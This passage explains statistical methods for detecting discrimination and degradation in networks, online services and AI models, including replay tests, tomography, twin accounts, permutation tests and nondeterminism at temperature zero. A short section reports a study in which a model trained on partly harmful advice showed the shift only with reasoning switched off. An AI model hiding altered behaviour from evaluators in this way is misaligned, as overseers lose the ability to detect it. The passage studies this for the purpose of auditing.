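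NANO had too few volunteers to test any real provider, so these results show only that the calculation works when the researcher knows all the confounders. Recruiting volunteers is harder for a tool that monitors people's traffic than for one that sends its own. NANO let users exclude websites and could shorten the addresses it reported, but hiding too much would have removed details needed for stratification.

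NANO estimates how using a particular provider affects a service. It compares the same service across providers and never compares services with one another, so even a correct estimate can't distinguish a provider that slows video from one whose whole network is congested. Glasnost and Wehe can make this distinction because they compare different traffic on the same line.

### When a confounder is missing

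Stratification assumes that, within a stratum, nothing else that affects performance differs systematically between providers. If the researchers in the invented example had not recorded the time of day, all the downloads would have fallen into one stratum, and provider A would have appeared to slow its customers' downloads by 12 Mbps. A million downloads would give almost the same wrong answer with a narrower confidence interval, which would make it look more trustworthy. A missing confounder can also hide discrimination, as server locations would have in Tariq's first experiment.

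Researchers have to list the confounders from their knowledge of networks, because no procedure can prove that the list is complete. Tariq proposed a partial check, in which a statistical model predicts the speed of each download from the provider and the recorded confounders. If the model's errors centre on zero and hardly correlate with speed, the list is probably not missing a major confounder. In the laboratory data, the correlations were between 0.01 and 0.08.

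This check is weaker than it sounds because the provider is one of the model's inputs. With the time of day missing, the model would learn to predict 14 Mbps for provider A and 26 Mbps for provider B, which would be right on average for each even though neither provider causes the difference. A correlation between the errors and speed might show that a variable was missing, but not whether that variable differed between providers.

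Recording and adjusting for every variable can also mislead. *The Internet as Sisyphus* (Salamatian, 2025) warns about colliders, variables that two others both influence. One example is the decision to run a speed test, which people tend to do when their connection is slow or when they have just changed provider. Suppose 500 customers have recently switched and 500 have not, and 10% of each group have slow connections. All the switchers run a test, while the others do so only if their connection is slow. Only 10% of the switchers' tests are slow, compared with all of the other group's, so switching appears to fix slow connections even though it made no difference. NANO avoids this bias because it records continuously, though, like Glasnost, it may attract people who already suspect their provider.

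Salamatian recommends that researchers draw a diagram of what influences what before they collect data, so that others can see and dispute their assumptions. He also demonstrates synthetic control, a method suited to cases where something changed on a known date. Network operators commonly believe that connecting to a local internet exchange, where networks swap traffic directly, reduces delay. Salamatian tested this in South Africa with eight groups of users, each on one network in one city, whose traffic had begun to cross an exchange in Johannesburg. For each group, he combined data from other groups that had not changed, weighting them so that the mixture closely followed the group's delay before the change. He then used the mixture to estimate what the group's delay would have been without the change.

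Delay fell in five of the eight groups and rose in three. The largest fall was 7.3 milliseconds, in the city of Polokwane. But when Salamatian ran the same analysis on groups that never used the exchange, shifts as unusual as Polokwane's appeared about a third of the time. None of the eight results was significant at the 5% level. With so few groups, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit, so it does not refute the operators' belief. Salamatian also notes that a new connection can change traffic on neighbouring networks, including those in the comparison mixture.

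### Random assignment of servers

Researchers cannot assign people to providers at random, but they can randomise which server each person connects to. M-Lab, the platform that hosts Wehe's data, also runs a popular speed test that sends each user to one of several nearby servers without considering their performance. The customers who reach one server should therefore resemble those who reach another in both recorded and unrecorded characteristics. Salamatian describes this as effectively a randomised experiment.

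Mathis (2026), in *Detecting Anomalous Topology, Routing Policies, and Congested Interconnections at Internet Scale*, compares speeds across network paths to find trouble between a customer's provider and the server. In São Paulo, M-Lab has three servers on different networks. In the last week of November 2025, customers of the provider Telefônica got almost the same range of speeds from all three. But for customers of another provider, Claro, speeds to one server bunched sharply at 100 Mbps, and a second server delivered fewer fast results than the third.

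The Telefônica results serve as a negative control because they show that the servers were equally capable. One of the three São Paulo servers was on Google's network, and Telefônica's customers got the same speeds from it as from the other two. This eases Salamatian's concern that M-Lab's cloud-hosted servers run on different equipment from the rest. Claro's customers must therefore have met different conditions on the way to each server. Mathis infers that some device was limiting each connection separately, because a shared bottleneck would have blurred the sharp peak at 100 Mbps.

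The data do not show who owned that device or why it was there, and speed tests alone rarely can. Sundaresan, Lee and colleagues point out in *Challenges in Inferring Internet Congestion Using Throughput Measurements* that identifying the congested link on a path requires finer techniques than existing speed-test platforms support.

### Looking inside the backbone

One such technique measures a single network along the path. Backbone providers carry traffic over long distances between other networks, and few people deal with them directly. In *Ascertaining the Reality of Network Neutrality Violation in Backbone ISPs* (2008), Zhang, Mao and Zhang reported the first evidence that some of these providers discriminated.

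Their system relied on a counter carried by every internet packet. Each router (a device that forwards packets) reduces the counter by one, and if it reaches zero, the router discards the packet and normally sends back an error message. By choosing the counter's starting value, the researchers could make one packet expire where it entered a backbone network and another expire where it left. If 1% of the packets aimed at the entrance and 5% of those aimed at the exit went unanswered, the extra losses probably happened inside that network. The researchers sent 200 packets to each point, so the smallest loss rate they could detect was 0.5%.

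The researchers compared web traffic with BitTorrent, Skype, an online game and generic traffic using UDP, a simpler alternative to TCP. The packets contained data recorded from real traffic. To limit confounders, the researchers sent all the traffic from the same computers, over the same paths, at the same time and with the same packet sizes. They also compared traffic that arrived from different neighbouring networks but crossed the same stretch of backbone. The study used about 750 computers at 300 sites and covered 19 providers over several weeks.

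The clearest case of discrimination by application was Tiscali, a European provider, where BitTorrent and web traffic had different loss rates on 221 pairs of paths, 8% of those tested. Moving BitTorrent to port 80, the usual web port, eliminated half of these differences. Blanking out the packets' contents had almost no effect. Tiscali was apparently sorting at least some traffic by port.

Discrimination by neighbouring network was more common. Six providers, including AT&T and Sprint, each had well over a hundred pairs of paths on which traffic from one neighbour fared worse than traffic from another. In about half of all such cases, the provider favoured a paying customer over a peer, a network with which it exchanges traffic as an equal. Zhang, Mao and Zhang acknowledge that people may disagree about whether this violates net neutrality, because the customer may have bought better service.

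Most of the percentages were small, and many were below 5%, the maximum false positive rate for a single test at the significance level the researchers used. They therefore also compared paths that shared the same neighbours on both sides, where they expected no difference. These controls were positive in at most 1% of cases, so the combined tests were evidently stricter than 5%. At UUNet, the rate was 3.6% for different neighbours and 0.5% for the controls, which is fairly convincing evidence of discrimination. At British Telecom, the rates were 0.4% and 1% respectively, so there is no good evidence that BT discriminated in this way.

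The routers' error messages include part of the discarded packet, so the researchers could also check whether the provider had marked it for a particular level of service. In five networks, the marks matched at least 70% of the differences in loss. The researchers did not know which marks meant high priority and chose the interpretation that best fitted the losses, which makes the match weaker evidence. Still, the marks show that these providers were sorting packets into classes.

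*Detecting Traffic Differentiation in Backbone ISPs with NetPolice*, by Zhang, Mao and Zhang, reports a study of 18 large internet providers over ten weeks in 2008. The study found four providers that treated applications very differently and ten that treated traffic differently according to the network it came from.

### Measurements that contradict one another

Routers may handle probes that expire along the way differently from ordinary traffic. Zhang, Mara and Argyraki's *Network Neutrality Inference* (2014) presents a method that needs only end-to-end measurements. It builds on network tomography, which infers the condition of individual links from the performance of many overlapping paths by solving a set of equations. Tomography normally assumes that each link treats all traffic alike. Zhang, Mara and Argyraki realised that if the equations have no solution, this assumption must be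 false.

Suppose three paths cross four links, a, b, c and d.

| Path | Links | Share of time free of congestion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a and b | 100% |
| 2 | a and c | 50% |
| 3 | c and d | 100% |

A path is free of congestion only when all its links are. If the links behave independently, the probability for the path is the product of the probabilities for its links. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums. With x for the logarithm of each link's probability, a neutral network must satisfy

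x(a) + x(b) = log 1 = 0

x(a) + x(c) = log 0.5 ≈ −0.69

x(c) + x(d) = log 1 = 0

No probability exceeds 1, so no x can be greater than zero. By the equation for path 1, x(a) and x(b) must then both be zero, and by the equation for path 3, so must x(c) and x(d). But x(a) + x(c) would then be zero, not −0.69. Link a is clear for traffic on path 1 and link c is clear for traffic on path 3, yet path 2, which consists of links a and c, is congested half the time. Link a or link c must therefore be treating traffic on path 2 worse than traffic on the other paths.

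Without path 3, there would be no contradiction, and an outside observer could not tell whether link a was deliberately slowing path 2 or link c was congested. Another path can sometimes settle this. Suppose path 4 crosses link a and then its own link e, and is also clear half the time. If c and e were independently congested, paths 2 and 4 would be clear simultaneously 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the time. If they are clear simultaneously 50% of the time, they are always slowed at the same times, and the cause must be link a, which they share. But path 1 crosses link a without any trouble, so link a is discriminating.

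The paper's main theorem states exactly when discrimination produces such a contradiction. It treats a discriminating link as several imaginary neutral links in a row. One carries all the traffic and represents the treatment that even the favoured traffic gets. Each of the others carries only one disfavoured group of paths and represents the extra harm to that group. Discrimination is detectable if and only if at least one of these imaginary links carries a set of paths that no real link carries. In the three-path example, the extra harm affects path 2 alone, and no real link carries only path 2. Without path 3, link c would carry only path 2, so the extra harm could be attributed to link c.

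The theorem assumes that the testers know which links each path crosses and that congestion on one link is independent of congestion on another. It also assumes that whenever a discriminating link drops packets from its favoured traffic, it drops packets from the rest too. The method compares paths, not kinds of traffic. If a provider slowed BitTorrent and every path carried the same share of it, all the paths would slow equally and the equations would still have a solution. In that case, the researchers suggest separating the flows on each path.

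To find the responsible link, the algorithm takes pairs of paths that share only one link or one short stretch of links. Each pair gives an estimate of how often the shared stretch is congested. These estimates should be similar if the stretch is neutral, so disagreement between them suggests discrimination. Real measurements never agree perfectly, so the algorithm separates stretches with small disagreements from those with large ones. It also adjusts for the amount of traffic on each path, because a neutral link can drop packets more often from a path that carries more traffic.

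The researchers tested the algorithm on artificial networks carrying real traffic. In one with 24 links, three of which slowed long downloads, it found all three and did not wrongly flag any neutral link. However, the stretches it identified averaged 2.7 links, so it often narrowed the problem to a few neighbouring links rather than a single one.

### Two suspicions that proved wrong

Mara (2018), in *Network Neutrality Inference using Network Tomography*, applied the method to the real internet. Mara showed that measurement errors can severely distort the results and developed a version of the method that allows for them. He then investigated whether a set of internet providers prioritized speed-test traffic, which would make their service look faster than it was, and whether they discriminated against BitTorrent. Circumstantial evidence suggested they did both, but Mara obtained reliable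 evidence that they did neither.

Both suspicions were plausible, since Comcast had interfered with BitTorrent traffic and providers benefit from good speed-test scores. As Mara points out, users who suspect their provider often check with inaccurate methods and reach the wrong conclusion.

### Finding the responsible provider

Even when Wehe's result is correct, it shows only that an app was slowed somewhere between the phone and the server. Another network on the path could be responsible, though people usually blame their own provider. *Localizing Traffic Differentiation* (Shmeis, Abdullah and colleagues, 2023) describes WeHeY, an extension created with Wehe's developers that looks for evidence that the user's provider is responsible.

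WeHeY picks two servers whose paths to the phone meet only inside the provider's network, forming a Y. Both servers replay the app's traffic at the same time, then a copy with its bits inverted. If both paths slow the original, WeHeY checks whether they share a bottleneck. A shared bottleneck must be inside the provider's network, because the paths share nothing else.

The check is simple when the provider limits each customer separately. Suppose a single replay reaches 2 Mbps. If one 2 Mbps limit applies to the customer, two simultaneous replays will share it and reach about 2 Mbps in total. If each path has its own 2 Mbps limit elsewhere, they will reach about 4 Mbps in total.

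If many customers share one limit, the speeds on the two paths add up less exactly, so WeHeY checks whether packet losses on the paths rise and fall together. Shmeis and colleagues found that comparing these trends worked much better than the conventional tomography they tried first, which labels a path as congested whenever its losses exceed a threshold. With a threshold of 4%, two paths through the same bottleneck could lose 3.9% and 4.1% of their packets and get opposite labels.

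The researchers tested the speed check on five American mobile networks that openly reduced video quality on some plans. It correctly located the slowing inside the provider's network in 90% to 98% of tests on four of them, but in only 16% on the fifth. The fifth carrier seems to let traffic through quickly at first and impose its limit later. The limit began sooner when two servers were sending at once, so the totals did not match.

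Shmeis and colleagues knew of no provider that admitted to a limit shared among customers, so they could test the loss check only in artificial conditions. The check found the shared bottleneck in all 319 experiments on a test network, but missed it in about 19% of simulations of more severe throttling. They also simulated two separate but identical limits, one on each path, which is about the hardest case for avoiding false positives. The false positive rate was below 4%.

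WeHeY can provide evidence that the user's provider treats traffic differently, but it cannot rule this out. It misses limits that apply to each connection separately and limits that delay packets without dropping any. It also needs a suitable pair of servers, which the researchers could find for at least about 38% of Wehe's users in April 2023. According to *Localizing Traffic Differentiation Practices on the Internet* (Shmeis, 2024), the system was still a prototype that ordinary users could not run.

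## Test accounts on search engines, shops and advertising systems

Internet providers mostly sort traffic by its content or destination. Search engines, shops and advertising networks can also treat people differently based on who they are, which they learn from accounts, locations and cookies (small files that websites store in a browser to recognise it later). To run a paired test on such a service, researchers have to vary the person, usually by inventing people, giving each a test account and changing one trait at a time. Some of the researchers who developed this approach in the early 2010s also built network tests. Arash Molavi Kakhki and Alan Mislove, for example, worked on both the record-and-replay system and the first large study of Google's search results.

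### Twin accounts

*Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2017) extended that 2013 study to other search engines and measured how much Google and Bing tailored results to the user. Two people who search for the same words can get different results for reasons that have nothing to do with them. The company may have just updated its index, its data centres may hold slightly different copies, or it may be running an A/B test, which shows a new version of the site to a random share of visitors. The previous search can also affect the results. When the researchers searched from Boston for "hawaii" and then for the clothing chain "urban outfitters", Google included results about the chain's shops in Hawaii. This effect wore off after ten minutes, so they left eleven minutes between searches.

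The researchers reduced this noise as much as they could by having all the accounts send the same search at the same moment, to the same data centre and from neighbouring internet addresses. They measured the remaining noise by comparing two identical accounts. In the gender experiment, they created a male account, an account with the gender "other" and two identical female accounts. Any difference between the two female accounts' results had to be noise. If the male account's results differed from a female account's by more than the two female accounts' results differed from each other, gender probably accounted for the excess.

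Hannák and colleagues measured differences between pages of results in two ways. The Jaccard index is the number of results that two pages share, divided by the number of distinct results across both. Two pages of ten results that share nine have eleven distinct results, so they score 9/11, or 0.82. Kendall's tau compares the order of the results and equals 1 when the order is identical. In a pilot test on Google, identical browsers had an average Jaccard index of 0.998 and an average tau of 0.88. Google returned almost the same results to both, but often in a slightly different order, so a difference in order alone does not show personalisation.

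Location clearly affected the results. Between accounts in different American states, the Jaccard index averaged 0.91 on Google, roughly equivalent to one changed result on every second page, and 0.87 on Bing. Being logged in also made a difference. The researchers found no effect above the noise from the choice of browser, the age or gender on the account, or a month of searching and clicking like a member of a particular demographic group. They cautioned that this did not rule out such personalisation, since they could test only some traits and some searches.

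The researchers also recruited 200 Google users and 100 Bing users. Whenever a recruit's browser ran a search, the study's server sent the same search from two fresh accounts. On Google, the rate at which the recruit's results differed from a fresh account's was 11.7 percentage points higher than the rate at which the two fresh accounts' results differed from each other. On Bing, the gap was 15.8 points.

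The 11.7-point figure for Google is uncertain because, for technical reasons, the recruits used the unencrypted version of the site while both fresh accounts used the encrypted one. In the pilot test, results from the two versions had an average Jaccard index of 0.95, compared with 0.998 for twins on the encrypted version. Hannák and colleagues considered this difference minor, but comparing the two fresh accounts could not reveal it, so it may account for some of the 11.7 points. However, Google turned off some personalisation on the unencrypted version, which would have lowered the figure.

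### Prices, and the twins that never matched

In their 2014 paper *Measuring Price Discrimination and Steering on E-commerce Web Sites*, Hannak, Soeller and colleagues applied the same design to ten large American retailers and six travel sites. They looked for different prices for the same product and for "steering", in which a site lists more expensive products first for some users.

Logged-in users of Cheaptickets saw different prices on about 5% of hotels, averaging $12 less. The site labelled these offers "Members Only", so they were not hidden, but they served as a positive control. Travelocity gave users of Apple's mobile browser about $15 off roughly 5% of hotels without labelling the discount. Home Depot showed more expensive products to people on phones, though the researchers acknowledged that this might be a side effect of running a separate mobile site rather than a deliberate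 policy.

On Expedia, the twin accounts never matched each other, but each consistently matched some other account with different traits. The researchers suspected that Expedia was using cookies to sort visitors into groups at random. If so, one of their test browsers, which deleted its cookies after every request, should have kept changing groups. It did, with 62% of its results matching one group, 21% a second and 9% a third. Two of the groups saw more expensive hotels near the top of the page. Expedia's executives confirmed that the company ran extensive A/B tests.

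Because of these groups, a test with only one pair of twins can mislead. Suppose two identical Firefox accounts had been placed in one group and a Safari account in another. The twins would have matched exactly while the Safari account differed from them every day, and the researchers would have blamed the browser. More searches from the same three accounts would not have helped, because each account could stay in its group for weeks. Using many accounts for each trait addresses the problem, because chance then spreads them across the groups.

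### Random assignment and the permutation test

In *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2014) used AdFisher, a tool for studying online advertising, to start hundreds of fresh browsers and randomly assign each one to a treatment, such as setting the gender to male or female on Google's Ad Settings page. Random assignment keeps other differences between the browsers from systematically biasing the comparison.

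They used a permutation test to decide whether a difference was larger than chance would produce. Suppose a tester runs eight browsers and counts how often a certain ad appears in each.

| Gender setting | Times each browser saw the ad | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 9, 7, 6, 4 | 6.5 |
| Female | 5, 3, 2, 1 | 2.75 |

The gap between the averages is 3.75. If the setting had no effect, each browser would have seen the ad just as often under the other label. The tester can therefore keep the eight counts, reassign the labels in every possible way and see how often a gap this large appears. There are 70 ways to label four of the eight browsers male. Only two give a gap of at least 3.75, the actual one and the one that swaps the labels of the browsers with counts of 4 and 5. The p-value is the share of arrangements with a gap at least as large as the real one, which is 2/70, or 2.9%. With six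 browsers, there would be 20 arrangements, so the p-value could not be below 5%.

Unlike the KS test used on internet speeds, this calculation does not require the measurements to be independent. Advertising measurements may not be independent, because the ads in all the browsers are paid for from the same advertisers' budgets, so an ad shown in one browser may affect which ads appear in another.

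Datta and colleagues could run only ten browsers at a time, and the ads on offer changed over time, so they ran 100 batches of ten and reassigned labels only within a batch. Because they did not know in advance which ads to count, AdFisher trained a classifier, a program that learned to guess a browser's gender setting from its ads, on 900 of the browsers. It then used the classifier's accuracy on the other 100 in place of the gap between averages. Testing on separate browsers prevented the researchers from mistaking a chance pattern in the first 900 for a real one. There are about 10²⁴ ways to reassign the labels within the ten test batches, so AdFisher tried a million chosen at random.

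### The job advertisements

In May 2014, the browsers visited 100 job websites and then collected ads from the Times of India's site. The classifier guessed the gender setting correctly for 93% of the test browsers, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The p-value was below 0.00005 after correction for the five gender experiments. The ads most typical of the male group were for a coaching service for executive jobs paying over $200,000. The male group saw them 1,852 times and the female group 318 times.

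Three experiments in July, similar to the one in May, found no significant difference. One of them repeated the May design exactly, but the coaching ads appeared only 48 times. All of these went to the male group, but there were too few for the test to detect a difference. The May finding therefore applies to one advertiser at one time, and is not evidence that Google generally showed women worse job ads.

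After browsers visited websites about substance abuse, 16% of the ads they received were for a rehabilitation centre, while the comparison group received no ads for the centre. This less famous finding held up better, and the difference in ads was also significant in all three July variations. Google's Ad Settings page was supposed to show users what Google had inferred about them, but it listed no interests for any of the browsers that had visited the substance abuse websites. Datta and colleagues suspected remarketing, in which a company advertises to people who have already visited its website.

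The researchers could not say who was responsible for either result. In the job experiment, the coaching service might have asked for its ads to be shown to men, or Google's software might have learned that men were more likely to click. The auction for advertising space could also have produced the difference, even if neither company targeted men. If other advertisers bid more to reach women, the coaching service would lose those auctions even if it bid the same amount for everyone. Because the researchers had assigned the gender setting at random, they could be confident that it caused the difference. But all three explanations would have produced the same ads, and the ads were all they could see. They noted that Google and the coaching service had enough information to find out who was responsible.

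### Invented accounts and real users

Researchers know the whole history of an account they invent, but the account may be too thin or artificial to trigger the treatment that real customers get. The alternative is data donation, in which real users let researchers record what a service shows them. *Crowd-assisted Search for Price Discrimination in E-Commerce* (2013) describes an early example, a browser extension that let shoppers report products they found suspicious and help collect the prices. The paper found price variations on both well-known and obscure sites, but shoppers who choose what to report will tend to pick suspicious cases.

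The 2014 price study used both real users and invented accounts, and the results did not fully agree. Data from 300 real users pointed to personalisation at four general retailers, including Sears, but the invented accounts triggered it at only one, Home Depot. Some real users saw prices hundreds of dollars higher than the comparison accounts did. Hannak and colleagues could not tell why, because the users differed in location, browser, past purchases and much else. The invented accounts could identify a cause only when they reproduced the personalisation.

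A test of the grocery service Instacart has the same limitation. In Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), volunteers filled identical baskets from the same shop at the same time and sent in screenshots. Of 437 participants, 193 supplied usable data. About 74% of the items had more than one price, and for those items the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest. Shoppers fell into distinct groups, much as Expedia's visitors had, and everyone in a group saw the same prices.

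Instacart said that it assigned customers to these groups at random and used no personal data. The results are consistent with that, since age, income, race and gender did not predict the prices people saw. However, with only 193 people across five tests, the study had little power to detect a modest effect. Twin accounts would have been a more direct check, because under random assignment even identical accounts should often land in different groups. Instacart dropped the programme that December (Associated Press, *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay*, 2025). The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has since ordered nine companies, including Instacart, to explain how they set prices (James, *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*, 2026). Such orders can obtain internal records, which shoppers' screenshots do not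 show.

### AI-driven accounts on X

Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, tried to make invented accounts more realistic while keeping control of them. They ran 1,120 accounts on the social network X for 24 days in November 2024, around the US presidential election. The language model GPT-4o read each post and decided whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or move on. It acted as one of 14 invented people, each with a political outlook and a background drawn from survey data.

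Each character had 80 accounts. Twenty kept the character's own details, twenty changed the age, twenty changed the gender suggested by the display name, and twenty changed the location, all of which X could see or infer. The model's instructions stayed the same, so a 25-year-old character's account could give its age as 55 and still follow the same rules for reacting to posts. A study of real users cannot separate these details from behaviour in this way. Using twenty accounts for each condition also avoided the weakness of a single pair of twins.

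Averaged over all 14 characters, the changes had little effect on how much political, toxic or polarising content X's algorithm added to the feed. Two of the 18 average effects were significant on their own, but neither remained so after a correction for the number of tests. Of the 252 effects on individual characters, though, 26 were significant at the 5% level, about twice as many as chance would produce. That count alone is weak evidence, because all three changes for a character share one comparison group, and an unusual group would create several false differences at once. But joint tests of all the effects were also significant for every kind of content measured.

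The likely explanation is that the same change pushed the feed in opposite directions for different characters. If appearing older raises the share of toxic posts by two percentage points for one character and lowers it by two for another, the average effect is zero even though X treated both differently. Morosini and colleagues call these results exploratory because twenty accounts per condition are few for so many comparisons. All the accounts were new, so X may have relied on their profile details more than it does for long-time users.

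## Ordinary variation in AI answers and the sample sizes it demands

A chatbot may give two identical accounts different answers to the same question, one right and one wrong, because it draws each fragment of text at random. Google search varies much less, returning almost the same results to identical accounts that search at the same moment. Before testers can show that an AI service treats someone worse, they need to know how much its answers vary when it treats everyone alike, and then collect enough answers to distinguish a real difference from that variation.

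### Network confounders and their AI counterparts

Most of the confounders that mislead testers of internet lines have a counterpart in AI services, which also add three of their own.

| Internet line | AI service | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Congestion | Server load and batching | Send both halves of a pair at the same moment |
| Network path | Region and hardware | Use one region and many separate sessions |
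| Access speed | Account tier | Use the same plan for both |
| Client software | System prompt and interface | Use the same interface and settings for both |
| – | Memory of earlier chats | Use fresh accounts or switch memory off |
| – | Staged experiments | Use many accounts per condition |
| – | Unannounced updates | Run both conditions throughout the test |

Load alone can produce a large gap between groups of runs. According to Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026), all of the company's Sonnet and Opus models had an error rate of about 10% for 37 minutes on 16 June 2026. A tester who finished one group of runs just before the errors began and started the other during them would have found a difference of about ten percentage points without any discrimination.

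Hardware is harder to control because users can't see which machine answers them. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, Tibo (2025) describes how OpenAI investigated complaints about Codex, its coding assistant. The team found that some older machines performed slightly worse and took them out of service.

Account tier is a confounder only if the tester suspects that treatment depends on something else, such as the user's country. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), a notice about an incident on 27 October, says that availability may vary with the customer's tier and the features in use.

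The system prompt can matter more than any of these. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's guide to Claude Fable 5.2, which reports that the model merged duplicated code in under 10% of runs by default, but in about 75% when the prompt included a sentence telling it that it owned the code. A company's app may add such sentences without showing them to users, so a tester who compares the app with the API (the interface through which other software sends requests) may be measuring only the effect of the prompt.

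Interfaces also control how long a model reasons before it answers, which can hide a difference completely. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a small model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model behaved like one trained only on correct advice even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful, and its behaviour changed only at 90%. With reasoning off, the same model's behaviour shifted steadily as the harmful share grew.

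Chatbots with a memory carry details from earlier chats into new ones. Google similarly carried one search over into the next for ten minutes, but a chatbot's memory can last far longer. Companies also commonly run staged experiments. Codex's engineers removed more than 60 feature flags, switches that let a company introduce a change gradually, and were still removing another 80. A company can also update a model without changing its name. Kaplan cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

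### Why answers vary even at temperature zero

Setting the temperature to zero often fails to remove the randomness. Temperature controls how often the software picks unlikely tokens (the fragments of text that a model produces one at a time). At zero it always picks the most probable token, so the same question should always get the same answer. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* described an experiment in which researchers sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open model 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

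The variation starts with rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds the 4s to 1,000 one at a time, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000 both times. If it adds the 4s together first and then adds 1,000, it rounds 1,008 up to 1,010.

The main cause of this variation is batching. To save time, a server processes several customers' requests together, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. The software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes, so other customers' requests can change how the server rounds the numbers behind someone's answer. The change is normally tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, it can reverse their ranking, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different word.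 Many engineers had blamed the chips, which do thousands of calculations in parallel and might finish them in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines Lab pointed out that a chip repeating the same calculation on the same data gives the same result every time.

When the researchers forced the software to use the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate trial, the fix increased the running time from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports similar results for another serving program. In sets of 50 trials, that program produced up to 18 different outputs in normal mode and one in deterministic mode.

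It is less clear how much this affects the quality of answers. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) points out that replacing "the" with "that" need not make a right answer wrong, but *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites research in which accuracy varied by double-digit percentages between runs of the same test at temperature zero. There is no obvious reason for rounding to favour wrong answers, so batching probably adds more noise than bias. At higher temperatures, according to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), this noise significantly affects tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 but hardly affects those with probabilities close to 0 or 1.

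Temperature zero can also exaggerate the differences between questions, as Miller (2024) shows in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* with true-or-false questions. The model always answers correctly if it would normally be right 51% of the time, and always answers incorrectly if it would normally be right 49% of the time. If the normal rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, this triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. It can also distort a test for degradation, because a fall from 51% to 49% on one question would look like total failure, while a fall from 90% to 60% would not show up. Testers should therefore use the temperature that ordinary users get and collect more answers to deal with the randomness.

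### Worse answers by accident

In August 2025, users began complaining that Anthropic's Claude models had got worse. Anthropic attributed the decline to three overlapping faults in the systems that serve the models (*A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, 2025).

The first was a routing error. From 5 August, it sent about 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests across servers made the error far more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, the company's coding tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. For Sonnet 4 requests made through other companies' clouds, the misrouted share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

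The other two faults began around 25 August and did not affect Amazon's or Google's customers. One sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English answers. The other, a bug in the software that prepares the model to run on Google's chips, sometimes excluded the most probable token.

A black-box test that compared Anthropic's own service with Google's that August could have found a real difference and correctly attributed it to the operator's systems. But if Anthropic's account is correct, the difference was not intentional. The company says it never reduces quality because of demand, the time of day or server load. Outsiders can't confirm that, but the symptoms fit an accident, since a deliberate attempt to save money would be unlikely to put Thai characters in the middle of an English sentence.

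The routing error was also "sticky": once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages usually did too. Fifty questions in one conversation could therefore all have gone to the wrong server or all to the right one, much as Expedia kept each visitor in one group for weeks.

Anthropic took about a month to fix the first fault, even though it could inspect its own systems. Its evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations its engineers could read. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected them with that day's change.

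The episode also weakened a defence that Anthropic's Jason Clinton gave in April 2024, when he answered similar complaints by saying that the model file never changed and that every server ran exactly the same software (quoted in Willison 2024). An unchanged file is good evidence that nobody has swapped the model, but users could still get worse answers from the same file because the 2025 faults were in the routing, configuration and supporting software.

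In October 2025, the Codex team investigated its users' complaints and found a collection of small causes rather than a single large one. These included a bug that made the assistant switch languages mid-sentence, which affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traced another wave of complaints to three changes in the company's products. On 4 March the company lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort to make it faster. On 26 March it introduced a bug that made the tool keep discarding its earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour. On 16 April it added a hidden instruction to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. At first the company could not distinguish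 the complaints from normal variation in feedback.

Anthropic says in the same post that it never intentionally degrades its models. The first change does not fit that statement well, because the company's own tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at the new setting, though a message in the product told users about the change. The word limit caused hidden degradation unintentionally. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, but a broader set of evaluations, run after the complaints, showed a 3% drop on one of them.

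### How many runs a comparison needs

An outsider looking for a drop of that size would need a very large test. Suppose a tester gives a service coding tasks and marks each answer as a success or a failure. Half the runs, one arm of the test, include the suspected trigger, and the other half do not. Call the true success rates p₁ without the trigger and p₂ with it. With n runs in each arm, the measured difference between the rates has a standard error (its typical distance from the true difference) of

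√([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n).

To be significant at the 5% level, the measured difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors. If the true difference were exactly that large, the measured one would fall short half the time. For 80% power, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. Solving for n gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

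For a fall from 50% to 45%, this is 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.2475) / 0.0025, or about 1,560 runs per arm.

| Fall in success rate | Runs per arm |
|---|---|
| 50% to 40% | about 385 |
| 50% to 45% | about 1,560 |
| 50% to 47% | about 4,350 |

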